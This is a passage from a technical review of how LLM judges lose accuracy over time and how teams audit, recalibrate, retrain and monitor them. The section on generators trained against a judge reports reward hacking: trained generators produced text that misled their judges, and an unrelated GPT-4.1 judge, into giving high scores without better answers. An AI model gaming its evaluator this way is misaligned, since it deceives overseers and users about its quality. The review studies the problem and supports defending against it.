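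Newer answers are probably harder to judge, because when a capable model gets a problem wrong, the mistake is often subtle and the rest of the solution looks sound. The untrained models' scores only roughly indicate how much harder newer answers are. These scores were between 28% and 41%, a range in which consistent accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model finds mistakes.

The refresh advantage is a better measure of staleness because the unchanged and retrained judges grade the same newer answers. It averages 4.1 points across the nine mathematics judges. The retrained judges lost an average of 1.1 points on older answers, so the benefit was specific to the newer generators. If newer answers were better training material in general, the retrained judges should have improved on older answers too.

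An outdated judge can still be far better than an untrained one. On newer answers, Mistral-24B scored 38.0% untrained, 65.4% with outdated DPO training and 69.7% with current DPO training. The outdated judge therefore kept about 86% of the gain from current training, while Llama with DPO kept less than half.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro. The trained judges did 0.1 to 1.8 points worse on newer answers, and the untrained models did 1.3 and 1.4 points worse. Retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that judges lose accuracy more slowly on knowledge questions than on long mathematical reasoning. That may be right, but the MMLU-Pro judges also had a seventh as much training data and were less accurate to begin with. They had learned less from their training answers, so they had less accuracy to lose when the answers changed.

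The study shows that a jump in generator ability can make a judge outdated. But its generators all date from between June 2024 and March 2025, so the four-point figure isn't a forecast for a judge grading models from late 2026.

### Grading older answers with a retrained judge

A team that replaces its judge may still need to grade an older generator, for example to compare it with a new one. On older answers, the retrained mathematics judges scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the judges they replaced. On MMLU-Pro, the difference ranged from −0.2 to +1.4 points.

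The losses on older answers are mostly smaller than the gains on newer ones, so retraining was worthwhile overall. Among the judges trained only with supervised fine-tuning, however, Llama gained 0.3 points on newer answers and lost 1.9 on older ones, and Ministral gained 2.0 and lost 3.3.

According to the paper's abstract, DPO-trained judges consistently improve in backward compatibility. The two smaller mathematics judges improved by less than a point, but Mistral-24B dropped by 2.3 points.

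Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee similar verdicts. Two judges that each get 66% of pairs right may be right about different pairs and may give the same generator different average scores. A team that compares last year's results with this year's should regrade both sets of answers with the same judge.

### Unfamiliar questions

Unfamiliar questions hurt Mistral-24B more than unfamiliar generators did. With DPO, it lost 9.4 points on unfamiliar questions, compared with the 4.4 points it gained from retraining on newer answers. The gap was smaller across all nine mathematics judges, with an average loss of 5.1 points and an average gain of 4.1. The loss was larger than the gain for six of the nine.

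The unfamiliar questions weren't harder in themselves. On newer answers, untrained Mistral-24B scored 37.7% for the familiar questions and 38.0% for the unfamiliar ones. The trained judge must have learned something about particular questions, probably including their correct answers. It was trained on solutions to each problem, along with verdicts on which was right, so it could later recognise the right final number without following the reasoning.

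The practical effect depends on what the judge grades. A team that grades new models on a fixed benchmark can make its judge more accurate by training it on that benchmark's questions. The judge will then lose accuracy when the benchmark changes, such as when a new year's mathematics competition replaces the old one. A judge of live user requests faces unfamiliar questions from the start, so its accuracy on training questions overstates how accurate it will be in use.

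The unfamiliar questions in this study came from the same collections as the training questions. A judge trained on mathematics and then given legal questions would face a much larger change, like those that lowered the early fine-tuned judges' scores on each other's test sets.

### Larger judges and continual training

Some of the paper's claims don't match its own scores, both in the preprint and in the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference.

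Mistral-24B gained 4.4 points from retraining with DPO, according to both the full table of scores and the chart in the conference version. The paper's text instead gives 7.6, which is the gain for Ministral 8B with both losses, and uses it to argue that larger judges benefit more. On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B, a small judge, gained the most from DPO, so size doesn't predict the benefit there. On MMLU-Pro, however, the larger of the two judges gained more with every recipe.

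Another part of the study tests continual training, in which an existing judge gets some extra training on newer answers instead of starting again from its base model. The researchers gave each DPO-trained mathematics judge about 1,000 more training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge. These are the scores on newer answers to unfamiliar questions:

| Judge | Not updated | Extra training on newer answers | New judge trained on newer answers |
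|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

By the paper's definition, the refresh advantage that remains after continual training is the difference between the last two columns, or 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points. Singh and colleagues instead report 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points and conclude that training a new judge has little left to offer. But those numbers match the difference between the first two columns, which is the gain from continual training. The numbers near zero mean that continual training hardly helped Ministral and Mistral-24B.

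The paper also reports that continual training improved future-proofing for all three judges, because their scores on older and newer answers moved closer together. For Llama, this was mostly because its score on newer answers rose. Ministral's gap closed because its score on older answers fell by 1.1 points while its score on newer answers stayed the same. Mistral-24B lost 1.7 points on older answers and gained 0.7 on newer ones.

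Updating a judge with a poorly chosen DPO strength $\beta$ can make it less accurate. The results above use a $\beta$ of 1.0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value used to train the original judges, Mistral-24B scored 62.4% on newer answers, three points lower than before the update. Llama did slightly better with that setting, at 38.4%.

Continual training may still be useful with more steps or a mixture of old and new answers, neither of which the study tried. On these results, a team that has the resources to retrain from the base model should do so, and a team that updates its existing judge should check that the update improved it.

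### Changes in style or in the mix of cases

Answers can confuse a judge even when they don't come from a more capable model. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested judges that decide whether an answer is harmful. They had a language model rewrite each of 100 human-labelled answers, half of them unsafe, once as a bulleted list, once as a news report and once as a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the old ones 99 to 100% of the time, so the right verdicts had barely changed.

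One of the judges was the classifier from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It is a version of LLaMA 2 13B fine-tuned for this task. These are the shares of unsafe answers that each judge missed:

| Judge | Original | List | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

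The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 unsafe answers in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. Its overall accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, because the number of safe answers it wrongly flagged dropped from 11 of 50 to 7.

Both changes lower the reported rate of unsafe answers. The classifier flagged 55 of the original answers and 39 of the stories, although each set contained 50 unsafe ones. A team whose generator had started to write in a more narrative style could mistake that drop for a 16-point improvement in safety.

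The test had only 50 unsafe answers, so the individual rates are imprecise, and WildGuard's rise from one miss to six could be partly luck. The rewriting was also deliberate, whereas a generator's style usually changes gradually. But rewriting answers separates style from content more cleanly than comparing two generators could. Judges for the same task can also respond very differently to the same rewriting. Llama Guard missed no more unsafe answers when they were rewritten as stories, but it raised a few more false alarms.

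The mix of good and bad answers can change as well. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) used prompted judges to score conversations with shopping chatbots from 1 to 5, while a second model periodically revised the prompt so that the judge's scores would match recent human scores. The team abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring conversations midway between two revisions, so the prompt was the same just before and after the change.

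In one test, the average error of a judge based on Gemma 4 rose from 0.34 to 1.04 points when the typical conversations changed. Its error was 59% lower than the original prompt's before the change and 11% higher afterwards. Revisions to the prompt had probably adapted its grading guide to the earlier conversations. Another judge based on the same model, whose revisions only selected worked examples for the prompt, had almost the same error before (0.56) and after (0.53).

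These figures come from three runs with about 50 conversations before the change and about 50 after it. They concern prompts, but fine-tuning can also adapt a judge to a particular mix of cases, and a fine-tuned judge is harder to revise than a prompt.

### Changed rules for what counts as good

An unchanged judge can become less accurate when the standard for scoring answers changes, even if the answers themselves do not. Kleinkop and colleagues list changed application policies among the causes of what they call judge drift, but their own experiments changed the conversations and kept the scoring rules fixed.

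Suppose a company trains a judge to pass customer-support answers that are correct and polite. A year later, the company also requires every answer to link to the relevant help page. The judge was not trained on this rule, so it still passes correct, polite answers without links.

If verdicts are pass or fail, the loss is easy to estimate. Let $A$ be the judge's agreement with people under the old rule and $r$ the share of answers whose correct verdict the new rule reverses. If the judge's mistakes are equally common on both kinds of answer, its agreement under the new rule is

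$$A' = A(1-r) + (1-A)\,r$$

If a judge has 90% agreement and a new rule reverses 20% of the correct verdicts, its agreement falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, or 74%. The first term covers answers the judge graded correctly and whose correct verdict is unchanged. The second covers old mistakes that the new rule makes right.

The new mistakes are also all false passes, because a stricter rule turns passes into fails. A judge's pass rate that used to be accurate is now 20 points too high. Answers without links benefit the most, which can change the ranking of two generators if only one of them adds links.

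A back-test can easily miss this. On a test set labelled under the old rule, the judge still agrees with the human labels 90% of the time. Comparing it with a stronger judge that uses the old instructions also shows no problem. The team has to relabel the test set and rewrite the stronger judge's instructions before either check can detect the problem.

Rules can also change without an announcement. New labellers may be stricter than the people they replaced, or a team may refine its idea of a good answer as it reads more examples. LinkedIn's team revised its grading policy over four rounds before training its judge. Had it made those revisions after training, the judge would have kept applying the original policy.

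A distilled judge learned the old rule from thousands of verdicts, so unlike a prompted judge, it usually needs new labels from its teacher and another round of training. A judge trained to follow criteria in its prompt may apply the new rule, but several early fine-tuned judges failed to follow new instructions, so the team should test it on answers that the rule affects. A simple requirement, such as including a link, is easier to check with a separate program, so that the judge grades only what it was trained to grade.

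### Generators trained against the judge

When a team uses the judge to improve a generator, the process favours answers that the judge overrates. The answers therefore change in ways that depend on the judge's weaknesses, unlike the changes described so far.

This can happen without any training. Suppose a team writes many versions of a generator's prompt and keeps the one with the highest average score from the judge. Each version's score is its true quality plus an error, such as extra credit for a style the judge likes. If quality and error are independent and roughly normally distributed across versions, then on average

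$$\text{real gain} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2} \times \text{apparent gain}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of true quality across versions and $\sigma_e$ that of the judge's error. If $\sigma_q$ is 0.3 points and $\sigma_e$ is 0.5, the fraction is 0.09 / 0.34, or 26%. A version that scores 0.8 points above average is really only about 0.2 points better. Grading more answers doesn't help, because the judge will overrate the same style every time.

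Reinforcement learning applies this pressure at every step and can expose weaknesses in the judge that no one had thought of. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* measured the effect using gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the standard of quality. Smaller judges learned from about 164,000 of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 9. Those judges then supplied the rewards for training three generators on a separate set of user requests, for up to 1,200 steps. After that training, gpt-oss-120b scored the generators' answers to 1,000 requests kept out of training.

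Generators trained by judges that gave scores without reasoning first eventually got lower scores from gpt-oss-120b, even though most reached the top score of 9 from their own judge. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for straying too far from the original generator didn't prevent it either.

With judges that had learned gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, the generators' scores from gpt-oss-120b now kept rising along with those from the training judge. When the researchers read the answers of one generator, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that its high scores came from text that misled the judges rather than from better responses to users. The text exploited a weakness that the small judge shared with the stronger gpt-oss-120b.

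The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in the training. On the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter generator scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. The other two generators did not reach that level on Arena-Hard, so this outcome isn't inevitable. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the trick didn't stop it.

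An ordinary back-test before training would not have predicted which judges would fail. The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers (Krippendorff's alpha) next to what happened when generators trained against it:

| Judge | Agreement before generator training | Generators' later scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell behind the training judge's |
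| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written for each request | 0.90 | Fell behind |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 0.86 | Fell behind |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | Kept rising, but misleadingly |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed. That agreement was measured on answers from models that had never been trained against the judge, so it is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on answers from a generator that has been trained against it for a thousand steps.

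The experiment is a severe test, since few teams optimise so hard against a single judge, and gpt-oss-120b was the teacher model for every judge it was later used to check. Even so, a team that uses its judge as a reward can't use the same judge to measure the result. Scores from an unrelated judge are better evidence, but GPT-4.1 also overrated the answers, and people found the problem by reading them.

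## When the stronger judge is replaced

A distilled judge with open weights can remain in use after its teacher is shut down, as LinkedIn's judge will after o3's shutdown. JudgeLM's teacher was GPT-4, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the March 2023 version as shut down in March 2026 and the June 2023 version as due to shut down in October. After such a shutdown, the student still grades as its old teacher did, but the team has to back-test it against a different model.

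When the teacher is replaced, the student's measured agreement with it can fall even though the student hasn't changed. Suppose the student matches its old teacher on 90% of pass-or-fail verdicts, and the new teacher matches the old one on 85%. If the two sets of disagreements are unrelated, the student and the new teacher both match the old teacher on 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of answers and both differ from it on 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, they agree with each other in both cases, for a total of 78%. A team that sees agreement drop from 90% to 78% might retrain the student even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

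The same jump can appear in corrected scores. If a team audits its cheap judge with a stronger one, and the stronger judge's replacement passes 45% of answers where the old model passed 50%, the generator's corrected pass rate drops five points at the switch.

Le and colleagues report that LinkedIn's people-search judge had a weighted kappa of 0.81 with o3 and 0.73 with experts. The 0.81 doesn't apply to o3's successor, but the 0.73 remains valid as long as the experts' standard and the searches stay the same.

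### Three kinds of change

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether newer judges are simply stricter, using three pairs of open models: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The judges scored research proposals from a set of 348, based on machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had already rated. The study made 14,882 calls to judges, including some later tests on commercial models. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses for each stage before they generated its scores.

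They describe the score that version $v$ of a judge gives to proposal $x$ as

$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^{\top} z(x) + b_v\big)$$

Here $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments on separate criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and $w_v$ gives the weight of each criterion. The constant $b_v$ raises or lowers every weighted total, and the function $g_v$ turns the total into the final score.

A new version can change the constant (the origin of the scale), the weights (and so the order of the proposals) or the function (and so the resolution). In this invented example, the old judge gives soundness a weight of 0.7 and novelty 0.3, and its score is simply the total:

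| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Constant raised by 0.5 | Weights changed to 0.4 and 0.6 | Scale flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 6 |

If the new judge's scores differ from the old judge's by a constant amount, the difference is easy to correct. The team measures it on a sample of answers scored by both judges and converts the old scores to the new scale, a step called calibration.

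When the stronger judge's weights change, two answers can swap places in its ranking. In general, no formula can convert the old scores into new ones, because two answers with the same old score may get different new scores. The team has to rescore its stored answers with the new version or keep using the old version.

In the last column, a one-point difference in the total changes the score by only a tenth of a point, and rounding removes even that. Calibration can't recover the lost differences, so the team should not use the new version, at least with that prompt.

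### What happened in the three replacements

The table gives each change in average score in standard deviations. Kendall's tau compares how the two versions ranked the larger pool of proposals.

| Replacement | Change on 48 test proposals | Change on the larger pool | Kendall's tau | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
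| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the 300 proposals in its pool the same score. At most 21 proposals could have scored higher, so the tie-breaking rule filled at least 69 of the 90 places in the top 30%. A random selection would have changed 70% of the top 30%, not much more than the 59% in the table.

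The new Mistral still responded to the content of the proposals. It wrote specific reasons for each score, and when the prompt asked only for a list of defects, it listed slightly more for flawed proposals than for clean ones (8.75 against 8.0). Its predecessor had listed fewer for the flawed ones. Rewording the scoring prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and on 48 code-review items the model used a normal range of scores. Teams therefore have to test a new judge on their own task with their own prompt.

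Although Gemma's average score changed little, Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest. It was also the better judge, as its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five models. A student distilled from Gemma 3 would probably agree less with Gemma 4 than with Gemma 3 because Gemma 4 had improved.

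The turnover figures are rough. An appendix gives 34 to 52% for the same three replacements, and some of that is noise. Scoring the proposals twice with the same version of Qwen changed 24 to 29% of its top 30%. Replacing the judge added about 12 percentage points of turnover beyond the noise for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Switching to a different model family usually caused more turnover, with a range of 40 to 77% across twelve pairings.

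Zhang and Yang also gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal, to test whether a difference in knowledge caused the gap. The list narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, and a list of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much.

### The 200-call audit

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to find out which kind of change has occurred before the new judge scores anything important. Both versions score an anchor set, a fixed set of items with human labels. Theirs has 12 clean proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The team then asks three questions in order:

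| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new version still tell items apart? | More than half of its scores are identical, or clean and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use it |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions' rankings match less well than two runs of either version | Rescore, or keep the old version |
| Has the average moved? | More than 10% of items cross the pass mark | Calibrate |

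Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing results from the three replacements, so the thresholds should be expected to fit those results. Two later pairs of commercial models are a fairer test. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchor set, and 12.5% of the items crossed the pass mark. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its cheaper V4 Flash. Both new models still separated clean proposals from flawed ones, and Zhang and Yang's diagnosis in both cases was to calibrate.

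Comparing the order would have led to a different conclusion for the GPT pair. The two versions' rankings of the anchor set had a Kendall's tau of 0.85, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 between repeated runs of each version. Gemma and Mistral fail the same test, as does Qwen, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a change of origin. If the test is this easy to fail, a team will often have to decide how much the order matters.

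Calibration may be enough for averages and pass rates. On 220 other proposals, 33% crossed the pass mark when GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, and calibration on the anchor set reduced that to 19%. Calibration helps much less with individual scores. For Qwen and Gemma, a single linear conversion removed less than 8% of the variation in score changes across proposals. A team that ranks or selects individual answers should rescore them.

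A random sample of ordinary answers is better for calibration than clean and flawed anchor items, though those are useful for testing whether the judge can tell them apart. A conversion fitted on 24 of the anchor proposals slightly widened Qwen's average gap, while one fitted on 40 random proposals from the pool typically removed about three quarters of it.

### Evidence from other replacements

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found similarly unpredictable changes in essay marking. Twelve prompted judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which has a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five comparisons involved an older and a newer model from the same developer:

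| Replacement | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have seen its average fall by 133 points even if its students wrote equally well in both.

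Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed that false decline on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Individual scores improved much less, with the typical error (root mean square) across the judges falling from 191 points to 160.

Measuring accuracy alone can miss such changes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They ran 18 tests of whether one judge was more accurate than the next larger or newer one, using answer pairs from LLMBar, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena.

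After correction for multiple testing, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable gain, on both LLMBar (from 46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release differed from the one before by more than 2.2 points. On PandaLM's data, the largest Qwen3 was no better than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%). MiniMax-M2.7 still showed position bias, changing 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts when the answers were swapped.

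These results are a good reason not to assume that an upgraded judge is a better standard, but they don't show that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable. The tests compare how many items only the old judge gets right with how many only the new one does. If an update corrects 50 verdicts and makes 50 others wrong, the test shows no difference, but a student trained on the old verdicts would disagree with the new judge on many of those 100.

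All three studies cover only a few replacements and use only prompted judges. None followed a distilled judge after its teacher changed. The student's loss of agreement follows from the arithmetic, but its usual size is unknown, so a team has to measure it.

### Bridging from the old judge to the new one

The way to measure it is to have both versions of the stronger judge grade the same stored answers while both are still available. Fiedler notes that guidance from LangChain and Microsoft already recommends rerunning evaluations on the same human-labelled data when a judge changes. For a distilled judge, the procedure also has to include the student:

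1. Store a random sample of recent answers, along with the questions, the grading prompt and the settings. Add some answers that people have found clearly good or clearly bad.
2. Have the old and new teachers each grade the sample twice with the same prompt. The second run shows how much each one varies by chance.
3. Have people label the sample without seeing any model's verdict.
4. Compare the two teachers with each other and with people, using the three audit questions.
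5. Train a trial student on the new teacher's verdicts, using the same base model and the same training items as before. Compare both students with both teachers on the stored sample, which must not overlap with the training data.

The number of answers to store depends on the smallest change that would matter. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays scored by both versions were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100. Comparing scores with people's labels requires a larger sample, as in any back-test.

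OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but preview models may get only two weeks. The recommended successor can change in the meantime, as o3's did from GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 to GPT-6.1 Sol by November. Access can also end abruptly. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English parts of the study, so there are no English scores for that model.

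The grading policy should stay fixed during the comparison. Le and colleagues warn that revising the policy can change the scores of an unchanged search system, which can look like a fall in quality, so they give each policy a version number. Even a small change to the prompt matters. Li imitated an unannounced update by giving the same judge a stricter prompt, which included an instruction to choose the lower score when unsure between two. Detecting unannounced changes takes continuous monitoring, which the next section covers.

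#### A worked example

Suppose a team stores 200 answers with pass-or-fail verdicts and finds these rates of agreement:

| | Old teacher | New teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Old student | 90% | 80% |
| New student | 81% | 91% |

The old student's agreement drops from 90% to 80% when the new teacher becomes the standard. The student and the answers are the same in both cases, so the whole drop comes from the change of teacher.

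The new student's 91% looks like an 11-point improvement on the old student's 80%, but it mainly shows that the new student has copied its own teacher. The human labels are a better guide to whether the switch is worthwhile:

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Old teacher | 83% |
| New teacher | 88% |
| Old student | 81% |
| New student | 86% |

The new student is five points better when measured against people, but this is still uncertain with 200 answers. The teachers disagree on 30 of them, and people side with the new teacher on 20 and the old one on 10. If the teachers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10% of the time. Before paying for a full set of new training labels, the team could have people label more of the answers on which the teachers disagree.

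If people had instead sided with the old teacher on 22 of the 30, the old teacher's agreement with them would be 89% and the new teacher's 82%. The new teacher would then be the worse standard, so the team should keep the old student and look for a different stronger judge.

LinkedIn's experience suggests that retraining a judge can be worthwhile when a better teacher is available. The people-search judge's weighted kappa with experts rose from 0.670 to 0.735 when the team improved the teacher and enlarged the training set from 230,000 to 312,000 examples. Because the team made both changes at once, the better teacher may account for only part of the gain.

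The table is also useful after the switch. Suppose the team keeps the old student, and three months later the student agrees with the new teacher on 74% of current answers. The change of teacher accounts for the drop from 90% to 80%, but the other six points need another explanation, such as new kinds of answers. Without the table, the team would know only that agreement had fallen from 90% to 74%.

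A team whose old teacher is no longer available can still make part of this comparison, because a distilled judge's original data contains the old teacher's verdicts. JudgeLM's validation set, for example, has GPT-4's scores for 5,000 pairs of answers that the judge never saw in training. A new stronger judge can grade the same pairs, and people can label some of them. The comparison covers only questions and generators from 2023, though, and the team can't rerun the old teacher to measure how much its verdicts varied by chance.

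## Re-evaluating the judge on a schedule and acting on the result

A frozen judge with fixed settings gives essentially the same verdicts on an anchor set every time. If its verdicts matched people's on 176 of 200 anchors in January, they will match on the same 176 in June, even if the judge now misgrades a third of a new generator's answers. Anchors can therefore reveal a change in the judge but not input drift. To detect input drift, a team has to collect answers from current traffic and have both the stronger judge and people grade them.

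### What each test can detect

| What changed | Cheap judge on anchors | Stronger judge on anchors | Agreement between the two on fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheap judge's prompt or software | Changes | Same | Usually falls |
| The stronger judge | Same | Changes | Usually falls |
| The answers or questions | Same | Same | Falls, unless both judges make the same new mistakes |
| The standard for a good answer | Same | Same | Same |

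Only new human labels reveal a changed standard. They also catch new mistakes that both judges share.

Running the cheap judge on its anchors is still worthwhile, because someone may have changed its set-up by accident. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for evaluation records, warns that the same weights can give different results under another provider or another version of the serving software. The run costs almost nothing, and any cluster of changed verdicts needs an explanation.

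Many test sets combine fixed and new items. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) aim to keep 65% of their test questions from one round to the next and replace the rest. A judge's test set can use the same split, but the two parts need separate scores. Suppose a frozen judge scores 88% on both parts, and then 80% on the next batch of new items. Its score on the fixed part is still 88%, so the combined score falls by only 2.8 points, to 85.2%, even though the score on new items fell by eight.

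A team needs more anchors to detect smaller changes, as Li found in the tests below. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 anchors for a judge that still works normally, and advise a larger check when a result is close to a threshold.

### Weekly checks at Netflix

A judge already in service can prove unreliable when it is first checked. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that a deployed GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.04, barely better than chance.

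*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes regular checks of the judges Netflix uses to decide whether a short explanation of a recommendation is good enough to show to members. These judges are prompted, but the same check would work for a fine-tuned one.

Each week the team samples about 300 explanations. The sample includes some that the judge passed at once, some that it passed after a revision and some that it rejected, with extra items from new titles. At least three people label each one, and the majority decides the correct verdict. The team then requires

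$$M_J \ge \bar{M}_H - 2s_H$$

where $M_J$ is the judge's result on some measure, such as the share of bad explanations it rejects. $\bar{M}_H$ and $s_H$ are the mean and standard deviation of the individual people's results on the same measure.

If three people catch 95%, 90% and 85% of the bad explanations, the judge has to catch at least 80%. In weeks when the items are hard for people too, this threshold drops, so the judge doesn't fail just because the sample was difficult. But the threshold can drop too far. If the three people catch 96%, 88% and 74%, the judge has to catch only 64%. With so few people, one careless labeller could lower the threshold enough to hide a real decline in the judge, so a team should probably set a fixed minimum as well.

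During a five-week trial, the judge met the requirement on every measure, including on new titles. No alarm went off, so the trial couldn't test how well the planned response works on live traffic. Kong and colleagues say they can't tell how the system would behave over a year or more.

Reading the explanations revealed problems that the measures did not detect. For example, some comparisons matched stand-up specials on surface-level tags even though the shows came from very different cultural contexts. When such a pattern recurs, the team rewrites the labelling guidelines and retunes the judges to follow them.

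### Li's monitor

A weekly check can miss a change for several days. Li designed a monitor that runs continuously and is meant to distinguish a fall in the quality of a system's answers from a change in the stronger judge. The tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the cheap judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the stronger one.

#### How it works

1. The cheap judge scores every answer on several criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness.
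2. The stronger judge scores a random 30% of the answers. As in prediction-powered inference, these scores correct the cheap judge's averages.
3. After every fifth answer, the stronger judge also re-scores one anchor, drawn at random from 200 with human scores.
4. One set of running totals tracks whether the answers have become worse, and another tracks whether the stronger judge has moved relative to the human scores.
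5. A rule compares the times of any alarms and decides which of the two has changed.

The running totals work like a gambler's money. Each starts at 1, and the monitor repeatedly bets a little of it that something has changed. For the anchors, the total after $n$ bets that the judge has become stricter is

$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\right], \qquad g_i = \frac{y_i - h_i + 1}{2}$$

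Here $y_i$ is the stronger judge's current score for the anchor and $h_i$ is the human score, both between 0 and 1. The rescaled gap $g_i$ is 0.5 when the two scores match, and $q_0$ is its average for the original judge. The stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier results, so it can't be adjusted after the outcome is known. A second total, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient.

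Suppose $q_0$ is 0.5 and the stake is 1. If the judge becomes stricter by 0.2 points, $g_i$ falls to 0.4 and each anchor multiplies the total by 1.1. After 49 anchors, or about 245 answers, the total passes 100. If the judge hasn't changed, gains and losses roughly cancel. For example, a gap of 0.4 followed by one of 0.6 multiplies the total by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

When nothing has changed, the chance that such a total ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however long the monitor runs. Five criteria and two directions give ten totals, so raising an alarm when any total reaches 100 limits the overall risk of a false alarm to 10%. In general, the alarm threshold is $2R/\alpha$, where $R$ is the number of criteria and $\alpha$ is the tolerated overall risk of a false alarm.

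The totals for answer quality follow the same principle, with one total for each combination of criterion and topic. Keeping the topics separate matters because a version that pooled them never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic.

When an alarm sounds, the rule allows a waiting period of $W$ answers:

| Alarms | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | No change detected |
| Anchor alarm, either alone or no more than $W$ answers after the quality alarm | The stronger judge changed |
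| Quality alarm, with no anchor alarm by the end of the waiting period | The system's answers became worse |

The reasoning depends on the anchors staying the same. Worse answers from the system can't affect the stronger judge's scores on the anchors, but a change in the judge affects its scores on both the anchors and new answers.

#### Results

Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. One dataset contained answers from AI assistants and the other contained summaries. To imitate a silent update, Li switched the stronger judge to Gemini 3.5 Flash. In other runs the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. These are the shares of runs with the correct conclusion:

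| Change | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Answers worse on one topic | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| New version of the stronger judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt for the stronger judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

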